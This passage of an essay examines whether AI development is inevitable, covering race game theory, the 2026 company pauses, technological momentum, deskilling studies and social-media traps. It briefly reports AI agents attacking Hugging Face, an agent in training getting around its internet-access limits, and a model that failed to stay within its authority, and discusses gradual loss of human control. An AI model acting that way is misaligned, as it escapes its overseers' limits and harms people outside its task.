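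Arguments from competition can also suffer from survivorship bias, as *No True Scotland*, an essay about which past societies count as evidence about technology, warns. Anyone who looks only at the societies that survived will tend to credit whatever technologies they had. The essay mentions that some Bronze Age civilisations fell to the Sea Peoples, who had a narrower range of technologies.

### How long competition takes

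A simple calculation gives a sense of the speed. Suppose that those who adopt a technology grow 10% a year faster than those who refuse it, so that the ratio of adopters to refusers, measured by the size of their economies, rises by a factor of 1.10 each year. If adopters begin with 1% of the total, the ratio starts at 1 to 99. They reach half of the total when it has grown 99-fold:

1.10^t = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln 1.10 ≈ 48 years

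Adopters have 90% of the total after about 71 years, but only about 9% after 24 years, when an observer might reasonably think the technology had failed to catch on.

Now suppose that governments tax the technology or restrict its use instead of banning it, so that the advantage falls to 2% a year. The same calculation with 1.02 in place of 1.10 gives about 232 years. Rules that only reduce an advantage can therefore delay the halfway point by more than 180 years, which for anyone alive today is much the same as preventing it. But the rules must cover all competitors, because adopters in a rival country without them keep their 10% advantage.

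Refusers can fall behind in this example without becoming poorer. If they grow by 2% a year, they are more than two and a half times as rich after 48 years, although their share has fallen from 99% to 50%. Whether the falling share hurts them depends on what the adopters can do with their greater size. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to an essay on AI and inevitability, points out that the Amish still live in the United States without much of its technology. It adds that in a feudal age, stronger neighbours would have conquered a less efficient society.

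Besides the danger of conquest, those who refuse a technology may have to bid against adopters for land, energy or food. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes an extreme case that the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered in 2018. If AI could replace human labour and also multiply quickly, the competition might make basic necessities too expensive for people to buy.

The real process is less regular than the calculation. Those who first refuse a technology often adopt it later, which speeds up its spread. Its advantage can also shrink once all the strongest rivals have the technology. Once enough people have reorganised their work around it, giving it up becomes hard even if the original advantage has gone.

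### A game with two players

Competition can also lead people to adopt a technology that all of them would rather do without. For example, two rival states, A and B, might be deciding whether to let AI make some military decisions without human approval. Each would like to be the only one that does, because its forces would react faster. But each would rather both kept human approval than both gave it up. The payoffs run from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

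| | B holds back | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A adopts** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by holding back. If B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and 1 by holding back. So A does better by adopting, whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both adopt and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does not help by itself, because it doesn't change the payoffs.

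An agreement with inspections can change the outcome, even without a world court to punish cheats. Let q be the chance that inspectors discover cheating early enough for the other state to adopt the technology too. A state that cheats while its rival keeps the agreement gets 2 if inspectors catch it in time and 4 if they do not, which is 4 − 2q on average. It would get 3 by keeping the agreement, so cheating leaves it worse off on average when q is above one half.

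Each state still has to worry that the other will cheat anyway. If A keeps the agreement and B cheats, A gets 2 when it finds out in time and 1 when it does not, or 1 + q on average. If both cheat, each gets 2. Let x be A's estimate of the chance that B keeps the agreement. A then does better by keeping it too whenever

x > (1 − q) / q

Rivals need to trust each other much less when inspections are good. If inspectors catch 60% of cheating in time, A should keep the agreement only if it thinks B is more than 67% likely to do the same. If they catch 90%, a chance of just over 11% is enough.

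Inspectors would find this harder with AI than with most weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what an AI system can do are imprecise. They also discuss a real case close to the example. Several countries have given assurances that seem to rule out letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and a state that was losing ground might find automation attractive.

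The payoffs are open to dispute. Some people want the United States to race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, because they expect it to give its owner a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if they are right, the race is extremely dangerous, because a state that expects a rival to gain complete dominance has a reason to threaten or attack it first. Rendall and colleagues add that racers may cut corners on safety until nobody can control the result.

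If such dangers reduced the payoff when both states adopt from 2 to 0, A would do better to hold back (1) if its rival adopted. This assumes that a lone developer with no close competitor would take more care. Each state would still prefer to be the only adopter, so the danger would remain, but adopting would no longer be the best choice regardless of what the other did. A government can also misjudge its rival's aims. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence, and they warn that the United States could provoke the race it fears.

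### Is the future of AI already written?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the strongest recent version of the inevitability claim in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Barriers can only delay its arrival. They argue that whatever anyone chooses, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, including AI agents that fully replace human workers. They conclude that the only real choice is whether to speed this up or leave it to others.

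The three men founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They gain if readers accept their conclusion, which is a good reason to check the argument but doesn't show that it is wrong. Drago's *Technocalvinism* is the most detailed reply. He has a commercial interest too, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to serve individual users rather than replace them.

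Barnett and his co-founders begin with the same kind of evidence as Kelly, inventions that several people made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that smelters still use to produce aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Barnett and his co-founders also estimate that the computing power needed to train OpenAI's language model GPT-4 became available only around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. They infer that inventions form a "tech tree", in which each depends on earlier ones, and that people discover this tree rather than design it.

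These cases show that the inventors were replaceable. If Hall had become a lawyer, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But Hall and Héroult had learned much the same chemistry and lived in economies with demand for the same metal. Their example doesn't explain how inventors come to share the same knowledge and aims. A list of double inventions also omits what people could have invented but didn't. As Drago notes, Greeks built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

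Drago also argues that modern AI arrived when it did because of decisions that had little to do with immediate profit. Google published the design behind today's language models instead of keeping it secret, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors who expected no return. Other people would probably have made similar advances eventually, so his examples are evidence that the timing wasn't fixed, but much weaker evidence that humanity could have avoided such AI altogether.

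### The Aztecs and the wheel

When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spaniards had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, street grids, money, nobles, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem that societies face.

But Spain had taken many of its techniques from elsewhere. The zero, which is on the list of similarities, reached Spain from India by way of Arab scholars. The example is therefore a single comparison, between the Americas and Eurasia as a whole. Writing is better evidence, since people in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica developed it separately. But *No True Scotland* points to Cahokia, in what is now Illinois, whose people built a complex and powerful hierarchical society without any writing.

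The wheel, another of their examples, is evidence against their argument. Drago reports that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but not on carts, even though the Maya built a raised, paved road more than sixty miles long. Some historians say this was because they had no animals that could pull a cart. Drago answers that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry goods on their backs.

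A determinist can say that the wheel was less useful in Mexico than in Europe. That may be right, but the determinist is then claiming that societies arrive at whatever technology suits their circumstances, not that they arrive at the same one. After the event, one can find circumstances to explain almost any outcome. Mexico has wheels today because Europeans brought them, which shows that technologies spread from one society to another, not that every society would have invented them.

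*No True Scotland* considers several grounds for setting all these cases aside as coming from societies too unlike our own, and finds most of them arbitrary. For example, if only societies that had certain technologies count as civilised, then all civilisations arrived at those technologies by definition. Surviving ruins are a poor guide too. In the second century AD, the Kushans built a wooden tower at least 400 feet high in what is now Peshawar, but it burned down after lightning strikes and left little trace.

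The essay takes a better reason for discounting early societies from the economist Robert Heilbroner. He thought technical change followed a much clearer path in the nineteenth-century United States than in ancient China or Rome, because economic pressure guides it under capitalism. This agrees with Dafoe, since determinism should hold best where competition is strongest. *No True Scotland* replies that premodern societies innovated too, and that the effects of one invention are easier to isolate when the next comes much later. But if Heilbroner is right, the example of the Aztecs and the Spaniards is weak evidence either way, and the case for inevitability has to rest on modern competition.

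### Bans that failed and bans that held

Barnett and colleagues also argue that governments have repeatedly failed to hold technologies back. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but could not stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, but its restrictions collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

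The governments in these cases had different aims. The monarchies wanted to control what people printed, and the American government wanted to keep its ability to read messages. Only Britain was mainly trying to keep a technology from other countries, and others have done that more successfully. China kept silk production secret from the West for centuries, even though foreigners would have made a fortune from it. Secrets are much harder to keep now, but silk shows that a large reward does not guarantee quick copying.

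Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes a surprising number of cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a strategically promising technology, even though many at the time thought it was inevitable. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more analysis. A case counts as restraint only if people could have had a useful technology and decided against it, and some of the candidates may not qualify. Early electric cars, for instance, had such limited batteries that drivers may have chosen petrol cars simply because they were better.

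*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* suggests that rules are better at preventing innovation than at stopping a finished technology from spreading. Inventing a technology takes educated people, capital, the rule of law and the prospect of profit, and few countries have all of these. Copying one is much easier, because the designs already exist and everyone can see the benefits. If the same is true of AI, governments have a better chance of restraining the few companies that can train the most capable models than of stopping people from copying a model that is already public.

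### Nuclear power and human cloning

Barnett and colleagues consider two apparent exceptions to the inevitability claim, nuclear power and human cloning, which many countries have restricted. They argue that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, oil, gas and dams could supply energy about as well and nearly as cheaply. They think nuclear weapons are the proper test, since nothing else could do what they do, and many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. They accept that cloning appears to be a genuine counterexample. But a country that cloned people would wait decades or even centuries for any real advantage, and cloning has been feasible for only about one generation.

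From this, Barnett and his co-founders draw the narrower principle that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, although people may be able to delay or regulate it. Drago objects that nothing could disprove this, because if people resist a technology, the principle's defenders can say that the advantage was not decisive. Barnett and his co-founders could answer this objection by saying in advance how large and how quick an advantage has to be, for example as a growth rate. They could then look for technologies that reached this threshold but that people still refused.

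The exception for substitutes also leaves more room for choice than it seems to, because people can create substitutes. Drago's example is renewable energy, which once cost far more than coal. Governments subsidised solar and wind power because of the harm that fossil fuels do, and production grew until they could compete on price. Competition then helped spread a technology that had at first depended on political decisions. People who want to avoid full automation could try the same approach with AI that assists people.

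Nuclear weapons only partly fit the principle. Nine states have them, but others that could probably build them have chosen not to. Stockpiles are far smaller than at the peak of the Cold War, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

### Tools or replacements

Barnett and colleagues start from the premise that a machine could in principle perform any task. They argue that a country that refuses AI will therefore grow more slowly than others and fall far behind. In the long run, they expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that helps them. A person with a vacuum cleaner must be in the room to clean it, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

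A country that refuses full automation could still use AI tools everywhere while keeping people in charge of the work. The competitive pressure on it would depend on how much faster a fully automated economy would grow than one that already had very good tools. If the difference is 10% a year, the growth example suggests that a few pioneers could overtake everyone else within about fifty years. If it is 2%, several generations would have time to decide otherwise. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and the advantage of full automation probably differs a great deal between cleaning rooms, treating patients and running a court.

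Drago thinks that tools could stay competitive for a long time, because more customers would buy them and developers would learn from that use. He based this partly on the fact that AI agents were still clumsy in 2025. That evidence is weaker now, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 showed. His stronger argument is that the technology people invest in first tends to get cheaper first. But this would also favor agents if people invested in them first, and he admits that he can't guarantee that his approach will work.

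### Built, built soon, and used in a certain way

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil treat three predictions as one: that people will build AI capable of replacing human workers, that they will build it soon, and that they will use it to replace nearly all workers. Their evidence best supports the prediction that somebody will eventually build it. Many groups have the knowledge and the motive, and after enough attempts one of them is likely to succeed. Even this depends on civilisation remaining able to do advanced research.

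The timing is much less certain, and the three founders themselves say that people can delay a technology. They are also hiring engineers to bring automation sooner. Drago finds it odd to work for something one believes to be inevitable, but a person can consistently want an inevitable thing to come sooner. Because the speed is a choice, however, the founders cannot justify speeding up by saying that the result is fixed. They need to show that faster is better. Their one short section on this argues mainly that automation would bring enormous wealth and medical cures for people alive today. That is a serious argument, but one has to weigh it against the risks of haste.

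*Water Above the Ocean*, which also takes a technological determinist view, criticises them on this point. It accepts that Britain was always going to lose its empire, but notes that Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions had to leave their homes. Even if the outcome is fixed, how people reach it matters a great deal. The paper also says that faster automation gives society less time to prepare.

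It is harder still to predict what people will do with a technology from the fact that they can build it. Chinese printers used movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it suited the Latin alphabet much better than a script with thousands of characters, and printing developed differently in China and Europe. The United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities in 1945, but nuclear states have since kept such weapons mainly as a threat. Likewise, a society could have AI capable of replacing its judges and still require a human judge in every court. Competition would put little pressure on that rule if most people cared more about who judged them than about the cost, but it would put far more pressure on a rule requiring human pilots in fighter aircraft.

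### The pauses of 2026

Anyone who thinks companies cannot stop has to explain why some leading AI companies voluntarily slowed down in the summer and autumn of 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI began a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, one of its main rivals, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier training environments for several weeks.

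OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Even within one company, building a technology did not determine whether people would use it.

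The same months also offer evidence for the other side. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, six days after restarting its largest run. OpenAI's pause didn't stop its competitors. Within ten days of the September incident, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, as Reuters reported, and Google had announced Gemini 4 Argon, according to 9to5Google. Anthropic had already dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its new policy was not to pause without a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

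Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. Both companies could let evaluators in without falling far behind. To slow down together, they would need an agreement and a way for each to check that the others were keeping it.

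The American president, Donald Trump, did not want a coordinated slowdown. He has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues recount, and in late September he said that he would never "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. His attitude makes a slowdown less likely while he is in office. But he has the power to decide otherwise, and if the outcome depends on who is president, technology alone did not determine it.

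These pauses all delayed particular models by only weeks or perhaps months, and don't show that anyone could hold back advanced AI for decades. They also followed incidents that had embarrassed the companies, which may have had commercial reasons to stop as well as worries about safety. But they do show that developers can stop training when they want to, and that the main obstacle to a longer pause is what they expect their rivals to do.

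By early October 2026, governments and companies had taken a few small steps towards changing those expectations. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for outside auditors but cannot be enforced in court. Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Such a channel lets one government warn the other after something has gone wrong, but to hold back together, each would also need to be able to find out in time what the other was training.

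## How reliance on a technology becomes hard to undo

A farmer in the 1920s may have bought a tractor to keep up with his competitors, but he could have refused it and accepted a lower income. His granddaughter, who runs the farm in 1970, could hardly go back to horses even if no neighbour threatened to undersell her. The fields that fed the horses now grow grain for sale, the blacksmith and the harness maker have closed, and nobody in the family knows how to drive a team.

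A town can come to depend on cars in a way that is hard to undo. At first, households buy cars because they are handier than the bus, which still runs. As more households do this, shops and employers move to sites with room for parking, and builders put up houses too far from shops and jobs for people to walk. The bus company loses passengers, cuts its timetable, and then loses more passengers. By then, even a household that dislikes driving needs a car. The first buyers could choose between a car and a good bus service, but their choices helped take away the bus service for everyone who came later.

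### Technological momentum

The American historian Thomas Hughes called this process technological momentum. He thought that determinists and their critics were each right about a different stage in a technology's life. While a technology is young, people can still decide its form and purpose. Over time, companies invest in equipment, engineers build careers on the technology, and lawmakers and schools design laws and courses around it. The technology then shapes society more than society shapes it, and becomes hard to stop or redirect.

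In a 1969 article, Hughes used the idea of momentum to help explain how the German chemical company IG Farben came to make petrol for the Nazis. One of its predecessors, BASF, had learned before the First World War to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen at high pressure. After the war, its engineers looked for other uses for this knowledge, and by 1927 IG Farben was making petrol from coal. Cheap oil and the Depression then made this unprofitable, but closing the plant would have meant writing off a huge investment. In December 1933 IG Farben signed a contract in which Hitler's government guaranteed a price and a market for the fuel. Momentum helps to explain why the directors wanted such a contract, though they could still have taken the loss.

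The idea of technological momentum describes the past better than it predicts how hard a particular technology will be to change. In the 1960s, Dutch planners were rebuilding towns around the car. Despite that momentum, many towns changed course after protests over children's deaths in traffic and the 1973 oil crisis, and built the cycle paths for which the country is now famous. The work took decades, and the Dutch still own millions of cars.

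### Sleepwalking into dependence

In *Technologies as Forms of Life*, Langdon Winner argued that people so often let this happen because they accept great changes in how they live without reflecting on them. He called this technological somnambulism, or sleepwalking. People think of technologies as tools they can pick up and put down, so they judge a car by each trip and overlook how cars are changing the town. A technology's makers are mostly not its users, and neither group thinks much about its long-term effects. The most important reason, for Winner, is that a technology rearranges everyday life and people soon take the new arrangement for granted.

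Reverse adaptation, Winner's term for adjusting aims to suit the available means, can make such a change look like a success. A town builds roads so that its residents can reach shops, jobs and friends. Its engineers can easily measure traffic speed, and over the years fast traffic becomes the aim. By that measure, a town where everyone drives ten kilometres to buy bread is doing well as long as the road is clear. Residents are less able to get what they originally wanted, but town officials no longer measure that.

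Winner's idea of sleepwalking best fits the early stages of dependence, when people could still easily stop using a technology but few see a reason to. Paying attention isn't always enough to end dependence. Many people notice that they have become dependent and dislike it, but stay dependent because they have lost a skill, would lose contact with other people, or rely on a system that a whole society can't do without.

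### Skills that fade

Airline pilots have worried for years about losing their skills to the autopilot. The New Atlantis' *The Tools of Their Tools*, a review of Nicholas Carr's book *The Glass Cage*, describes decades of evidence that pilots who mostly monitor instruments become worse at flying by hand. In February 2009, the autopilot of a plane approaching Buffalo, New York, disconnected because the plane was close to stalling. The captain pulled back on the controls when he should have pushed forward, and 50 people died. Carr suspects that dependence on automation lay behind such errors. A single crash isn't enough to show this, and automation has generally made flying safer, according to the review.

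Medicine offers a more direct test. In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when doctors used to the software work without it. Four Polish clinics introduced it in late 2021 and then used it only on randomly scheduled days. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

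The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, on days without it, they found one in only 22.4%. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, though the true effect could be much smaller. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and looked less carefully when it was off.

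The study has no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so other changes at the time could explain its result. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The patients differed too, and although the researchers adjusted for age and sex, Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks that other differences probably remain. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors had lost skills in this way.

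A Norwegian trial has since given a more reassuring result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 examinations, first without AI software, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using the software and in 27.2% after giving it up, which is not a significant difference. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting gain or loss.

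The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days when they were tested, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors work without the software again. Their trial can't prove this, because beginners would have improved anyway over the several years it ran, and some of them did few examinations in the last phase. But if the suggestion is right, the dependence is easy to undo, and a clinic could limit it by regularly switching the software off and checking how well its doctors perform without it.

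### Traps that other people keep closed

People can keep all the skills they need to live without a technology and still find it hard to give up because everyone else keeps using it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, describe an experiment on this with more than 1,000 American college students. They define a product market trap as a product that people feel pressure to use because others do, even though they would prefer that it didn't exist.

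The researchers asked student users of TikTok and Instagram how much money they would want to deactivate their account for four weeks while other students kept using theirs. They then asked the same question but said they would also ask the other participants at the university to deactivate. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or want to be paid, for all participants, including themselves, to leave. The answers could have real consequences. For example, the researchers would draw an amount at random and offer it only to a student whose answers implied she would accept.

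| Average among current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to be paid for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Wants to be paid for leaving when others get the same request | $39 | $37 |
| Would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

Judged by the first row, students value these apps highly. The last row suggests that on average they would be better off if nobody on campus had them. Both can be true because the alternative is different. Let U be how well off a TikTok user is when everyone uses the app, N how well off she is when everyone uses it except her, and Z how well off she is when nobody does. The averages then give

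U − N = $55 and Z − U = $24, so Z − N = $79

Over four weeks, being the only student without TikTok is about $79 worse for her than being on a campus with no TikTok at all. Staying on TikTok with everyone else is $24 worse, so she stays. Users who wished a platform gone most often said they still used it for fear of missing out, which 76% of such Instagram users gave as their main reason. They know what they would prefer but can't get it by themselves.

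The middle row suggests that an appeal to leave together might not work either. Even when users knew that others would get the same request, they wanted $39 to give up TikTok, perhaps because they expected many to refuse. A rule that applied to everyone could get them all to leave, but it would also bind students who like the app.

Students disagreed more than the averages suggest. Only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having it on campus, so more than half were not trapped in this sense. For TikTok the figure was 60%, yet only 33% of TikTok users said in a survey that they would prefer a world without it. Perhaps many would welcome a month's break on campus but not the end of the app. College students may also differ from older people and children. And the students couldn't be sure that a mass deactivation would happen. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) report in a draft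 of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that it depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, and that participants put its chances at about 45% for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely valued the platforms even more negatively, so this doubt probably didn't cause the result.

Only 5% of the students said they would prefer a world without map apps. The woman who navigates by app may depend on hers as much as a student depends on Instagram, but other people's use of the app doesn't make her wish it didn't exist. Products other than software can also trap people. In the 2023 draft, 44% of people who had bought themselves luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex said they would rather live in a world without those brands.

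### Infrastructure that nobody can switch off

A student who left Instagram would miss some parties, but if a country lost its electricity, people would soon start to die, because water pumps, hospitals and food supplies all need power. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that AI could become infrastructure of this kind, and calls the result an erosion of control. Companies first let AI write emails and do office work. Because it works so fast, rivals have to use it too, and people then need more AI to keep up with the AI already in use. In time it supervises departments and runs supply chains too large for anyone to follow. People lose the skills to take over, and switching the systems off would cut off their livelihoods. Armed forces cannot give up AI either, if an enemy who kept it would defeat them. There is no coup, and every step seems sensible because it saves time or money.

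This is a forecast, and the paper offers little evidence that companies have gone far along this path. Its comparison with the power grid also supports a milder conclusion, that people can depend completely on a technology and still direct it. No country can switch off its grid, but people still decide how to generate the electricity, what it costs and who gets it first in a shortage. To conclude that control erodes, one must also assume that the system makes the decisions itself and that people can no longer judge or correct them, which was never true of the grid but could become true of AI.

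A company can keep people who know the work and test whether they can do it without AI, much as hospitals test their emergency generators. This costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so a company under pressure will be tempted to cut it. The argument is strongest where the pressure is greatest and a failure would hurt people outside the company, who have no say in the matter.

### The drift argument

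The idea behind this forecast is much older than AI: a population may come to have no practical choice but to accept the decisions of machines, although nobody decided to hand over power and no machine tried to take it. Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published an early version in 1863, in a newspaper letter titled *Darwin among the Machines*. He wrote that machines were developing much faster than any animal, and that more people every day were spending their lives tending them. He called for a war to the death against machines, and added that if people could no longer fight it, this would prove that their servitude had already begun. Butler was at least half joking, but he had noticed that machines can gain power over people without wanting it, because people serve them out of self-interest.

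In a 1960 article in *Science*, Norbert Wiener warned that people may be too slow to control a machine even if they understand it and are allowed to stop it. For example, a car may hit a wall before its driver can see the danger and brake. A right to overrule a machine is therefore of little use if its decisions take effect before anyone can review them. Wiener had also written in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that some people could use machines, though helpless by themselves, to control everyone else. On that view, a population that gradually comes to accept machine decisions may be accepting the decisions of whoever owns the machines.

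The best-known version of this argument appears in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay that Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published in *Wired* in 2000. Joy took it from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, who had killed three people with homemade bombs. Joy condemned the murders but thought the argument deserved an answer. According to the argument, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results, while society grows too complicated for people to make the necessary decisions intelligently themselves. The machines are then in effective control, and people can't turn them off because they depend on them so heavily that doing so would amount to suicide.

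Better results from machines' decisions don't by themselves put the machines in effective control. People remain in control if the results are better by their own standards and they can still change the machines' goals. An airline passenger, for example, chooses her destination even though she can't fly the plane. Problems begin if people later want something different and the machines no longer respond, or if the results get worse and nobody is competent to notice. The argument also leaves out the options between accepting every decision and turning everything off. People who depend on a complicated system can usually replace one part, change the supplier or have a second system check the first. These options can disappear too, but the argument needs an explanation of how.

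### Why dependence can be harmless

Butler gave a good answer to his own letter in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which the people of an imaginary country have destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years for fear that the machines would enslave them. One of their writers had argued against the destruction because he regarded machines as extra limbs, and a man with a spade as a man with a longer forearm. People have always depended on such limbs. Our ancestors relied on cooking for so long that people who eat only raw food often struggle to maintain their weight, yet nobody thinks this dependence means humanity has lost control.

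People also depend on one another, and a city dweller who can't grow wheat is not at the mercy of farmers, since many of them compete to sell it to her. By leaving the wheat to them, she gains time to become a nurse. The same can hold for machines, even when a skill does decline. Suppose software raises the share of examinations in which a doctor finds a polyp from 30% to 38%, but her rate without it falls to 24%. These invented figures are close to the gain among the Norwegian beginners and the loss among the Polish experts. If the software works in a share p of her examinations, she finds more than before as long as

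38p + 24(1 − p) > 30, so p > 3/7, or about 43%

Software that works nearly every day is reliable on average, but that average can mislead if the failures come at the worst moments. An autopilot tends to hand over to the pilot when something has gone wrong, which is when she most needs to fly well. If every hospital uses the same product, one fault can also affect all of them on the same day.

### Who can leave, and how

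Whether reliance on a technology amounts to a loss of control depends first on who can end it. No Swedish driver could safely have started driving on the right by herself, but the government moved the whole country from the left to the right on a single morning in September 1967. Students in a social media trap also have a collective way out if their university or parliament can act. If only the supplier can end the arrangement, users have much less control, even if they are happy with the service.

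Being free to stop using a technology matters little if stopping would be too disruptive. Zhou's hospital at Stanford tried detection software for three months, found no significant benefit and stopped using it. Stopping was easy because no doctor had forgotten how to work without the software and no other department relied on it. Similarly, OpenAI could shelve an unreleased model in 2026 more easily than it could withdraw one that thousands of businesses depended on.

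How hard it is to stop relying on a technology also depends on how quickly people have to give it up. Germany agreed in 2000 to give up nuclear power and closed its last reactors in 2023. It had time to build other plants, although critics say it burned more coal as a result of the phase-out. Closing every reactor within a week would have been far more dangerous. A country may be able to end its dependence on a technology over twenty years but still be helpless if the technology suddenly fails or war breaks out.

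Finally, someone has to be able to do the work another way. In the 1990s the United States Naval Academy cut back its teaching of navigation by the stars because satellites worked better. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because it feared attacks on GPS. This was possible because merchant officers, among others, had kept learning the method. A society needs only enough people with an old skill to use it in an emergency and teach it to others. When AI makes complicated decisions, the skill most worth keeping may be telling good decisions from bad ones.

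Designers can help a skill survive or speed its decline. As Carr points out, early spell checkers marked a misspelt word and left the writer to correct it, so she learned something. Autocorrect fixes the word before she has noticed the mistake. Predictive text goes further and suggests what to write next. She can switch it off in a few seconds at no cost, so by these measures she is free to stop using it, but it may already have influenced what she wanted to say.

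## Whether choices shaped by feeds and AI advice are still one's own

After a quarrel, a woman texts her sister. She types "I'm so", her phone suggests "sorry", and she taps the word and sends it. Nobody made her apologise, and she could have typed "angry" instead. But no one can tell from the message alone whether she chose to apologise or just went along with the suggestion.

A choice is meaningful when the person knows what is influencing her, has real alternatives, and would endorse the choice on reflection. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A woman who apologises on an AI's advice lacks awareness if she thinks the apology was entirely her own idea. She would lack a real alternative if her parents had threatened to throw her out unless she apologised. She doesn't endorse the choice if she rereads the message the next morning and thinks it wasn't what she felt. All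 three conditions come in degrees, so a choice can be more or less one's own.

### Desires that a person endorses

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of endorsement in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He observed that people have desires about their own desires. His main example is a drug addict who hates his craving and wants not to act on it. When this addict takes the drug, Frankfurt says, a force other than his own will moves him to do it. Another addict has the same craving but is content with it, so he takes the drug willingly. Frankfurt also imagines a "wanton", who has desires but doesn't care which of them he acts on.

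Three people scrolling through a feed at midnight could feel differently about what they are doing, even though the company's records would look the same for all three. One is annoyed with herself and wishes she wanted to sleep. Another is enjoying it and sees no reason to stop. The third has never thought about it.

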